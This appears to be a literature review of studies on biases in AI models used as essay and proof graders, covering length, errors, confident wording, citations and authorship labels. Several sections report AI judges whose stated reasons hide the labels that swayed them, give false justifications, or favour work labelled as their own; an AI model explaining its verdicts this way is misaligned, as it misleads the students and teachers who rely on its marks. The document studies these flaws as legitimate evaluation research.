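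Some researchers have found a bias against length when AI models mark student essays. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models, the newest being GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, mark about 5,300 essays by American school pupils and by university students learning English. The models gave higher marks than human markers did to short, undeveloped essays, and lower marks to longer ones with small mistakes. On the school essays, agreement between models and human markers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was below 0.30, compared with 0.72 between two human markers.

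The researchers then read the essays that had caused the largest disagreements. Many of the weak ones were readable but short, with little support for their claims, and the models often gave them credit for answering the question. Even the essays with the highest human marks contained mistakes, most often in spelling. The human markers seem to have overlooked these, while the models often pointed them out in their feedback and gave a lower mark. Mathew and colleagues think human markers forgive small errors when the argument is well developed, but they say the available data can't test this.

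A judge that squeezes its marks together could produce part of this pattern even if it ignores length. People tend to give long essays high marks, so a judge that avoids high marks will underrate them. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, provide a better check because they correlated length with each judge's ranking of the essays, which squeezing mostly preserves. They tested 18 open-weight models on 1,000 essays by American pupils. The correlation with length was 0.73 for the human marks and 0.42 for the typical model. On a six-point scale, the typical model overrated the shortest fifth of the essays by 0.52 points and underrated the longest fifth by 0.78. The three best models each gave one 610-word essay a 3, while the human markers gave it a 5.

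### Why the results differ

Most of these studies use human marks as the standard, but the link between those marks and essay length varies. Human marks correlated strongly with length in Rangel and Davalos's school essays and hardly at all in OpRaise's university essays. An AI judge that gave the same moderate credit for length in both settings would therefore look biased toward long essays when compared with the university markers and biased against them when compared with the school markers.

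Rangel and Davalos's results partly support this. Across their seven essay questions, the correlation between length and human marks ranged from 0.58 to 0.80, while the models responded to length in much the same way on every question. The models' marks always followed length less closely than human marks did, but the gap varied from 0.08 to 0.40. The models agreed most with people on the questions where human marks depended least on length.

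The type of extra text also matters. When a pupil writes 500 words in the time that a classmate writes 200, the longer essay has usually developed its points further. Walsh and Ivan's padding added almost nothing but words. A judge can reward development and ignore padding, but we can't tell from a correlation between marks and length whether it does.

The evidence is more consistent on errors and informality than on length. In a controlled experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, AI judges took marks off for rough prose, and Mathew and colleagues saw models do the same with real essays. A long essay with many small slips can lose marks for them even if the judge rewards length. Walsh and Ivan's system shows that AI judges don't have to penalize such slips, at least for short answers and a narrow set of criteria.

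None of these experiments had the strongest current models mark real student essays both before and after a change in style. Newer models do seem to mark more like people. On the first 50 of Rangel and Davalos's essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.73, about the same as the agreement between two human markers. But with only 50 essays, the true figure for Fable 5.1 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

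### Are human markers any better?

Style sways people too, and length is the clearest case. Rangel and Davalos built a formula that used only the word count, and set its grade boundaries with 100 essays that people had marked. On the remaining essays, its agreement with the human marks reached a QWK of 0.69. None of the 18 models did as well without similar help from human marks, and two human markers agreed only slightly better with each other, at 0.745. Much of this link between length and marks may be legitimate, since longer school essays usually contain more argument. But it makes high agreement with these markers weak evidence that a judge attends to reasoning. It also helps to explain e-rater's behaviour, since its designers had fitted it to human marks.

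Errors affect human markers as well. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which trained markers gave very different marks to texts with and without spelling mistakes. In some cases the rubric includes marks for polish. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the marks that three Korean literature and language students had given to 6 student essays and 24 AI-written ones. The AI essays scored 18 points higher out of 100 on average, and 45% of that gap came from two of the 16 criteria, correct spelling and a suitable level of formality. Every marker gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The markers were following the rubric, so the result reflects the rubric more than a weakness in the markers. Six student essays are also too few to generalise from.

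The halo effect was also first found in people. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly for physique also tended to rate him highly for intelligence, leadership and character. He thought the correlations were too strong for the officers to have judged each quality separately.

The most famous demonstration that style can sway people's judgment used a lecture, not an essay. In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to give a charming but deliberately empty talk on game theory, and introduced him as Dr Myron Fox, an expert on the subject. The 55 people who saw the talk, live or on video, included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, and most of their ratings were favourable.

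Critics have objected that the experiment had no comparison lecture with real content, so it couldn't show how much better a good talk would have done. The audience may also have enjoyed the talk without thinking they had learned from it. Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad tested this in 2014 by showing the original recording to students. The students liked Dr Fox too, but when asked directly, they mostly didn't believe he had taught them anything.

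These weaknesses aren't acceptable in a model judge just because people share them, but the effect of replacing human markers with AI depends on how much the human markers already reward style and length. At the three universities in the OpRaise study, human marks had almost no relationship with vocabulary, sentence complexity or length, so AI marking might well have given style more influence. In a school where marks closely follow word count, AI marking might reduce the influence of length.

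One human marker may admire ornate prose that another finds irritating, so a second marker can sometimes correct the first. Three language models correct each other less if they have the same preferences. In the OpRaise study, the models' marks were very similar, and averaging them did not stop the marks bunching in the middle. If all three models give too much credit for a wide vocabulary, averaging won't remove that bias either.

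## Do judges reward confident, loaded or one-sided wording?

A writer can slant an essay without making it longer or more polished. Much of the research on slanted wording starts from Wikipedia, whose editors must write from a neutral point of view. When editors change a sentence to make it more neutral, they often say so in a comment, so researchers can pair the sentence an editor thought was slanted with its replacement.

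### How researchers measure slant

*Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) sorts 100 of these edits into two kinds. Framing bias comes from words that take a side or express praise or blame, such as "McMansions" for large houses. Epistemological bias comes from words that make a statement seem more or less believable. For example, "Kuypers claimed" invites doubt, while "Kuypers stated" does not. The table applies these categories to an invented sentence about the scribes of Harnwick: "Marrable writes that printers took work from the scribes."

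| Type of slant | Rewritten sentence | Share of the 100 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: one-sided term | Marrable writes that *profiteers* took work from the scribes. | 38% |
| Framing: intensifier | Marrable writes that printers *shamelessly* took work from the scribes. | 19% |
| Epistemological: word with an added implication | Marrable writes that printers *stole* work from the scribes. | 25% |
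| Epistemological: verb of saying that casts doubt | Marrable *claims* that printers took work from the scribes. | 11% |
| Epistemological: hedge | Marrable writes that printers *may have taken* work from the scribes. | 4% |
| Epistemological: verb that presupposes truth | Marrable *reveals* that printers took work from the scribes. | 3% |

Many of these words are slanted only in some contexts. "Reveals" is fair if historians generally accept that printers took the work, but not if Marrable is the only one who thinks so. "May" is fair when the evidence is thin, but it can also cast doubt on something well established. So a marker often has to know the subject to tell whether a word is slanted.

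Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected about 180,000 sentence pairs from Wikipedia edits for *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*. They added demographic bias to the existing categories of epistemological and framing bias. It covers assumptions about groups of people, such as using "his" for any lead programmer. The boundaries between categories are blurry. Recasens and colleagues classify "murdered" in place of "killed" as epistemological because murder implies an unlawful killing, but Pryzant and colleagues classify "pilfered from" in place of "based on" as framing, though it implies theft.

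People also disagree about which words are slanted. Pryzant and colleagues showed crowdworkers sentences in which an editor had changed one word, and the crowdworkers identified that word only 54% of the time. The best program scored 76%, but it had been trained on about 50,000 similar edits. Edits that differ from the editor's can also be reasonable. In a small sample of cases where a program made a different change, about 80% of its changes also made the sentence neutral.

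More recent work often labels whole sentences. In CheckThat!, a research competition, teams build programs that classify sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. According to *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), the guidelines count opinions, sarcasm and discriminatory language as subjective, but reports of other people's opinions as objective. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a news-checking tool that uses such a program to score each sentence, then gives the whole text a subjectivity percentage.

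Some of the rules for labelling sentences subjective or objective would work badly for essays. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) told its model to label sentences with direct quotations as objective, because the task concerns only the views of the article's author. An essay could therefore quote only its own side and still look objective. The same instructions label speculation and predictions as subjective, which would count against a historian who carefully writes "probably". This rule is also hard to apply consistently. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) gives a prediction, "The trend is expected to reverse as soon as next month", as an example of an objective sentence.

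Neither approach can detect an omission. An essay on the guild that never mentions the plague may not contain a single slanted word.

### Which qualities predict a judge's choice

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges choose the better response in 50,013 pairs, mostly chatbot answers and summaries. The judges ranged from very small models to Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, but included none from OpenAI or Anthropic. In separate calls, each judge also said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or assertiveness. The researchers used these answers only if they stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. They then fitted a formula for each judge:

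Pr(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Each *d* is +1 if response A has more of the attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. Each *w* is that attribute's weight, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. A large weight, positive or negative, means the attribute helps to predict the judge's choice when the other 86 stay the same.

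| Attribute | Rank for predicting judges' choices (of 87) | Rank for predicting reference labels (of 87) | Accuracy | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 2 | 1 | 78.8% | 0.288 |
| Calibration | 7 | 5 | 75.2% | 0.252 |
| Confidence | 35 | 41 | 65.2% | 0.152 |
| Qualification | 61 | 50 | 64.6% | 0.146 |
| Assertiveness | 62 | 45 | 64.9% | 0.149 |
| Hedging | 70 | 83 | 54.3% | 0.043 |
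| Forcefulness | 82 | 70 | 60.3% | 0.103 |

The last two columns are based on reference labels, not the judges' own choices. Each pair came with a label marking which response was better, according to people, another AI or a benchmark. Accuracy is how often the response with more of the attribute was the one labelled better. Strength is the distance of accuracy from 50%, so 64.9% for assertiveness becomes 0.149. The more assertive response was usually labelled better, but so was the more qualified one, by almost the same margin. Better answers may have tended to have more of both.

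In the first column of ranks, which covers the judges' own choices, assertiveness came 62nd, qualification 61st and forcefulness 82nd. This suggests that confident wording had little separate influence. But the ranking uses only the size of each weight, so it doesn't show whether judges liked or disliked an attribute. Assertiveness, confidence and forcefulness also overlap, and the formula may have divided a single effect among them. Logical validity came only 47th and rigour 65th, perhaps for the same reason, so a low rank doesn't prove an attribute is unimportant.

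Calibration, which is how well a writer's confidence matches the evidence, came 7th. That is encouraging, since a judge of argument should care about it. However, the judges found calibration much harder to recognise than assertiveness. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85% of the time about which response was more assertive, but only 62% of the time about which was better calibrated, where guessing would give 50%.

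### Adding confidence or doubt to an answer

Experiments that change the wording give better evidence of cause. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a set of answers with added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but". The phrases did not affect whether an answer was correct, and the judges had a reference answer to check against.

Confident phrases did not make AI judges more likely to accept an answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they had no added phrase, 91.2% when they sounded confident and only 73.7% when they sounded unsure. Most of the five AI judges showed the same order of preference. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, at 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for unsure ones, though they marked only 100 questions.

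Expressions of doubt could reverse a judge's ranking of two models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but in 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers.

Newer judges do better on a similar test. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 factual questions and had a language model make each wrong answer sound certain and each right answer sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. In EMBER's equivalent comparison, GPT-4o scored 90.3% and the smallest Llama model 52.2%, though on different questions.

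Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the unedited answers, so some of the errors may come from gaps in the judges' factual knowledge. Warning the judges about confident wording raised the accuracy of the two weaker ones to about 96%. That improvement is hard to interpret because the right answer was always the hesitant one, so a judge could have improved just by marking down confident answers.

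How much assertive wording sways a judge also depends on the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate answer more assertive shifted the probability of a verdict by about 4 to 11 percentage points under the ordinary prompt. The shift was at most 2 points with the most resistant prompting method and 8 to 14 with the most susceptible. The judges' explanations often changed to match the confident wording, so tone may have affected a verdict even when the explanation sounds sensible.

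Telling a judge to disregard confident wording might make it fairer on factual questions but even worse at catching overclaiming in essays. A judge that can answer a factual question correctly can ignore the tone. In an essay, however, the degree of certainty is part of the claim, and in the test of scientific claims, judges already missed most deleted hedges and added intensifiers.

The closest evidence on loaded language in these experiments concerns emotional tone. The older judges that Ye and colleagues tested tended to prefer unemotional answers. Yin and colleagues used an existing test for the opposite bias, a preference for positively framed answers to science questions, and Opus 4.6 chose correctly 86.4% of the time. Without results for unedited answers, we can't tell how many of its mistakes the framing caused. Calling printers "profiteers" also differs from sounding cheerful or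 angry, because it accuses them of something.

### Marks for prejudiced essays

In *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) tested whether automated scorers mark down prejudice. They had small language models answer 50 essay questions on sensitive subjects, such as quotas for women on company boards. Some prompts told the model to write as "a terrible person" or in the style of the web forum 4chan. The researchers labelled 100 of the essays as ordinary argumentative essays and 190 as harmful, because they were discriminatory, incited hatred or defended something "that could be morally condemned".

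Four older essay-scoring programs, trained on marked essays, gave the harmful ones higher average marks, by between 0.04 and 0.51 points on a six-point scale. The language models did the reverse. The table gives their average marks, with the ordinary essays first and the harmful ones second:

| Judge | No rubric | With rubric | With rubric and harm guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.83 / 2.99 | 5.09 / 3.15 | 4.98 / 2.12 |
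| Llama 3 8B | 4.84 / 3.78 | 5.02 / 3.41 | 5.17 / 2.59 |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.66 / 3.74 | 5.58 / 4.89 | 5.04 / 3.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.78 / 3.24 | 4.89 / 4.00 | 4.77 / 3.29 |

The paper also gives 3.14 as the harmful essays' average for Llama 3 with the rubric. It concludes that both kinds of scorer often give harmful essays higher marks than ordinary ones, but its averages show this only for the older programs.

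Three of the four models gave harmful essays higher marks when they were given the rubric, which did not mention harm. The rubric usually raised the marks of ordinary essays too, so the gap between the two groups narrowed only for Qwen2 and Mistral. Adding the researchers' definition of harm to the instructions lowered the harmful essays' marks for every model. Agreement with human markers on real essays also rose, by 0.007 to 0.019 in QWK. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that human markers consider ethics, but such small gains could have other causes, including the instruction to reconsider the mark.

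These are small, old models, and the study can't show why they gave the harmful essays lower marks. Those essays were not edited copies of the ordinary ones, and a model imitating "a terrible student" may also argue badly. Nobody independently marked the quality of their arguments. There is some evidence that newer judges object to harmful content itself. In Cao and colleagues' formula, harmfulness had the largest average weight of all 87 attributes, and it counted against a response. But relatively few pairs of responses differed clearly in harmfulness, and those pairs were not essays.

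### Should prejudice cost marks?

One view is that a marker should judge only the argument. A mark for reasoning is a poorer measure of how well a student reasons if it also depends on whether the marker approves of the conclusion. Philosophy teachers often ask students to defend positions that they or their classmates find repugnant, and a student who does this well has shown the skill being tested. Kim and colleagues' third criterion, defending something that could be morally condemned, might well penalise a careful essay in favour of legalising kidney sales.

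The other view is that prejudice is usually a failure of reasoning or evidence. Suppose an essay explains the decline of Harnwick's guild by saying that the townspeople were lazy by nature. This explanation relies on a stereotype without evidence, and it doesn't account for the guild having lasted three centuries. A marker who looked only at the argument would take marks off. They would also take marks off an essay that judges a whole group by a few anecdotes, or leaves out the evidence against its generalisation.

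Under both views, a marker can deduct marks for a faulty premise they can identify, which covers much of what people mean by a prejudiced essay. The views differ on essays whose reasoning is sound by the usual standards but whose conclusion or language is offensive. A school may have good reasons to act on such an essay, but it can do so through a separate criterion or a conduct rule, so that the reasoning mark still measures only reasoning. One check is to replace the group in the essay with another, such as accountants. If the marker would still reject the inference, the reasoning is at fault.

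### Testing for slant and for agreement with the writer

A judge might also give higher marks to conclusions it shares. This is mostly harmless on factual questions, where a knowledgeable judge gets the right result by preferring the answer it believes, but it would be unfair when judging an essay on a disputed question. None of the experiments above tests for this preference, and none separates the effect of loaded wording from the quality of the argument in a long essay.

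An experiment could do both by extending the four-version design described earlier for ornate prose. For each of, say, 50 disputed questions, the researchers would commission a strong essay on each side, then make four versions of each essay, with plain or loaded wording, and with or without one piece of evidence the conclusion needs. The loaded versions would use words like "profiteers" but express no more certainty than the plain ones. They would also keep every rival explanation, because removing one would weaken the argument itself. Subject experts who didn't know the experiment's purpose would check that the wording edits had left the argument intact.

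Comparing plain and loaded versions of the same argument would show whether judges reward or penalise loaded wording. The researchers could also remove the evidence from both versions and check whether the loaded version's score falls less, which would suggest that loaded wording helps to hide the missing evidence.

Agreement is harder to isolate, because the essay on one side may simply be better. Using two judges with opposite views would help. Suppose judge A, asked directly, says that the press ruined Harnwick's guild, and judge B says that it didn't. Judge A gives the "yes" essay 72 and the "no" essay 64, while judge B gives them 68 and 66. Both prefer the "yes" essay, so it may really be stronger. If *q* is the true difference in quality and *a* and *b* are the bonuses that each judge gives its own side, then:

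*q* + *a* = 72 − 64 = 8

*q* − *b* = 68 − 66 = 2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *a* + *b* = 6, or an average bonus of 3 marks for agreeing with the judge. This assumes that both judges respond equally to quality. A single pair of essays could also give this result by chance, so the researchers would have to average over many questions. They would also need judges whose opinions differ. If the available models mostly share opinions, human markers with known views could replace judge B.

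## Do citations and signs of authority raise a score?

Version A of the invented account of Harnwick's guild has three citations, but none of them supports the step its argument depends on. An AI judge might still give it a higher score for having them. A judge can count the citations and the different works they refer to, but it can check whether a source supports a claim only if it can open the source or learned its contents in training. That support matters most to an argument, and most of the judges in the experiments below had no way to check it.

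### Number and variety

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) examined the number and variety of citations separately. They used 12,249 pairs of AI-written answers from SciArena, a project in which 102 researchers chose the better of two answers to a scientific question. Four open-weight models then judged the same pairs. Unlike the researchers, the models could not look up the cited sources.

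The study measures variety by Shannon entropy:

variety = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites Marrable four times scores 0. One that cites Marrable and Oestrick twice each scores 1, and one that cites four works once each scores 2.

Hou and colleagues then fitted a regression for each judge, and one for the human choices:

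log-odds(A preferred) = *w*₁(variety) + *w*₂(number) + *w*₃(age of sources) + *w*₄(length) + *w*₅(unique content) + adjustments

Each term in brackets is the difference between answers A and B, in standard deviations. The adjustments account for factors such as the subject and which models wrote the answers. The table shows by how many percentage points the chance of choosing A changes when a difference grows by one standard deviation. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

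| Judge | Variety of citations | Number of citations | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) |

All four models favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did. None clearly favoured a larger number of citations, and two preferred fewer, so the common claim that AI judges reward more citations needs qualifying. Because the regression holds variety constant, the negative figures mostly reflect citing the same works more often, not adding new sources. A new source usually raises both variety and number, and for Llama the gain from variety could easily outweigh the loss from number.

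These are correlations, and an answer that draws on many sources may be better researched. The pattern also varies between datasets. On 169 pairs from a second collection, ResearchQA, variety mattered more to people (+11.7 points) than to any of the models, and number had no significant effect on the models' choices.

Some answers in ResearchQA also had citations with no matching entry in the reference list, or listed references that the text never cited. A judge could find these faults without opening any sources. People were less likely to choose answers with these faults, but the faults had no significant effect on the models' choices.

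The models did react when Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists and left the answers unchanged. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the models 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer an answer. Wrong years in the past lowered preference more than years in the future, which is odd because a future publication year is obviously impossible. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points. The models were clearly reading the reference lists, but this doesn't show that they checked whether the references were valid.

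### Does a citation make a claim more believable?

Ye and colleagues found that invented citations changed some older AI judges' verdicts. One explanation is that models are more likely to judge a claim true when it has a source. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested this directly with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The prompts attach real and invented citations to true and false claims, and also present each claim without a citation. The seven models tested were mostly small, but included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

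Invented citations raised every model's error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 17.6% to 37.3%, while DeepSeek V3.2's rose only from 13.0% to 16.3%. Real citations also raised this error rate in six of the seven models.

On false claims, invented citations led to fewer errors from Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but slightly more from the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. Khurana and colleagues attribute the errors on true claims to "authority pressure", but that explanation doesn't fit the first three models well. A model that relied on citations would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones, and these models did the reverse. Citations seem to have made them more likely to reject a claim, whether it was true or false. Some of this effect was reasonable, because half the citations came from a different field than the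 claim.

The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. Citing an invented article from a leading journal had about the same effect as citing one from an obscure journal.

AuthorityBench tests whether models believe single claims and involves no marking. Whether a judge believes a claim may not determine whether it gives an essay credit for the reference. The results are a reason to test how citations affect essay marks, but we can't predict from them whether citations would raise or lower those marks.

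### How often do sources support the claims?

If citations were nearly always accurate, a judge could safely take them on trust. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in research reports by 14 AI models, which had searched the web to answer 130 questions. A program paired each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

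| Model that wrote the report | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini had almost the same share of working links, but Opus's sources supported its claims about twice as often. A judge that can't open the links would miss most of this difference.

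More searching made the problem worse. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. A long report with an impressive range of sources may therefore be less reliable than a short one.

The true rates of support may be somewhat higher than these figures. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the writer may not have meant it to cover. The checking model also failed a claim if it was uncertain. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand to bring it into line with human judgment. Their method does show that a judge with access to the sources can at least attempt the check that matters.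 (A later section covers citation errors in legal answers.)

### Labels for experts, people and machines

AI judges can also be swayed by who supposedly wrote a text. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (*The Silent Judge*, 2025) had two models compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a label to each text, such as "written by a human expert in the field", then swapped the labels within each pair. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and the other was labelled as coming from "an unknown source", but 44% of the time after the swap.

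Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points toward answers dated 2025 and away from those dated 1950, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 16. For the stories, labelling one text as human-written and the other as AI-written shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points toward the text labelled human, and Gemini's by 22.

A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six older judges with more labels. The largest shift, 74 points, came when Qwen3 compared stories by "educated" and "uneducated" writers. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small, inconsistent effects.

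Some of these labels are reasonable evidence on factual questions. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a reader who can't check the facts has some reason to trust an expert. It is harder to justify using these labels to judge a story, or whether an essay's conclusion follows from reasons that are all on the page.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested how authorship labels affect the judgments of models and people. They took 30 of the styles in Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched the intended style. Without labels, the models chose the two about equally often. They chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with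 the labels swapped, a shift of 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 points for people.

Labels saying who produced a piece of work may also affect a judge's score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models most often raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, regardless of who produced it.

The effects on newer judges look smaller. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon mark the writing quality of four of his texts out of 10, changing only the filename. A filename that credited an AI model lowered GPT's average mark by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12, compared with a filename that was neutral or gave his first name.

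The effects on some individual texts were larger than those averages. Claude gave one text 0.75 points more when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival, and another text 0.56 points less. The largest gap between two filenames on the same text was 0.85 points. A school that checked only the average effect could miss unfair marks for particular students.

We can't conclude that newer models are less biased, because Popov also used a subtler label and had the judges score each text separately. Side-by-side comparisons, which the earlier experiments used, tend to magnify small differences.

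The experiment closest to judging arguments found almost no effect of labels on models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, some of which contained fallacies. On a five-point scale, people gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40 with no label and 3.35 when they were labelled as human-written. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings under every label. Labels may have had little effect on the models because they were asked specifically about logic, while the other experiments mostly asked about overall quality or style. Rating each comment separately may also have helped.

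### Can we trust a judge's written reasons?

The explanations judges give for their marks rarely reveal these biases. In *The Silent Judge*, neither model's explanations ever mentioned a label, even though the labels had changed many of the model's choices. They referred instead to qualities such as clarity and completeness. In the follow-up, the six judges mentioned the labels in about 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories.

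On factual answers, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 mentioned the date labels more often than the other four did, in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. Both also often mentioned the writer's ethnicity, which had almost no effect on their choices. So the factors a judge mentions may not be the ones that affected its verdict.

A judge may use the same feature of a text to support opposite verdicts. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which a model judged the same two passages, first with correct labels and then with the labels swapped. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. In 96% of those, it also used at least one feature to support opposite verdicts. With correct labels, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the "extensive phonetic representation" in the published Cockney version. When the label credited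 that version to AI, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible".

Some explanations were false. One exercise forbids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose this version in 11 of 38 runs when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, and in 23 of 36 when it was mislabeled as human-written. GPT-4o mini explained its choice by saying that the passage left out the letter throughout.

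A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of what produced a mark, but its claims about the essay can still be useful. If a judge writes that an essay on Harnwick never considers the plague, a teacher can check that against the essay. But if it writes that an essay is "rigorous and well sourced", the teacher can't tell whether it was responding to the argument or just to the footnotes. To find out, the teacher would have to get the essay marked again with different footnotes.

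Making the judge collect evidence before it decides may help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, five small open-weight models compared summaries that had false labels and then were given the true labels. With the ordinary prompt, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Telling them to first consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference. When they had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries using only those notes, they changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

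That experiment mostly used pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words, so a tie was usually the right answer. The note-taking method produced many more ties, which probably explains part of the improvement. The method may work less well on essays that differ in quality, and a judge could still choose quotations that support a verdict it already favours.

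## Why do judges overlook missing steps in an argument?

The clearest evidence on why judges overlook missing steps comes from formal logic, where a computer can check whether a step is missing, and from mathematics, where experts usually agree about this. Such oversights are hard to study in essays because people often disagree about whether anything is missing.

### Filling the gap for the writer

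A judge may supply the missing premise itself. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles made of rules and facts and asked them to prove a conclusion in as many ways as they could. A model then translated each step of the proofs into symbols, and the theorem prover Prover9 checked whether the step followed from the premises it cited.

One proof by the model QwQ-32B cited two statements, which the paper shortens to "Operational" and "Dispensers", and concluded "Controlled". Those two statements aren't enough. If ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove", then:

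Operational, Dispensers ⊬ Controlled

Operational, Dispensers, (Operational and Dispensers → Controlled) ⊢ Controlled

The rule in brackets was on the puzzle's list, but the proof never cited it. Prover9 rejected the step, while the model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues think the judges found the conclusion plausible and filled in the rule themselves. This explanation is a guess, because a judge that never checked the step would also have accepted it. The researchers don't report how often this happens.

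This gap was fairly harmless because the rule was true in the puzzle and the judges could read it there. Filling a gap does more damage when a reader would dispute the missing premise.

Judges also made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid step. One step in another proof concluded that there was no infection from three premises: either A or B is true, A rules out infection, and B rules out infection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected the step when it judged alone, but the step passed when the same model only translated it and Prover9 checked it.

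DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with human annotators on 71% of whole proofs. Its "thinking" version and Gemini 3 Pro each agreed on 84%. All three had reference proofs to compare with. The method using Prover9 agreed on 95% without any.

### Looking complete

A proof may also get high marks because it has all the parts a good proof would have. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7, then looked for the judge whose marks were closest to the experts'. The best judge, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from OpenAI's o3, which is given a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

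The researchers then read 50 proofs that ProofGrader had badly misgraded. Some of the overrated proofs followed the structure of the marking scheme closely but depended on a false central claim. Others used sophisticated methods without showing that those methods applied. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument around a "height function" but never showed that certain paths don't cross, which the argument needed.

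o3 marked proofs much more leniently without the reference solution and marking scheme. It gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. One proof got 7 out of 7 without them but 1 out of 7 with them, because it relied on an inequality that is false for some numbers. Of the 20 proofs whose marks differed most with and without these materials, 80% were presented in a sophisticated way but contained a fundamental logical error.

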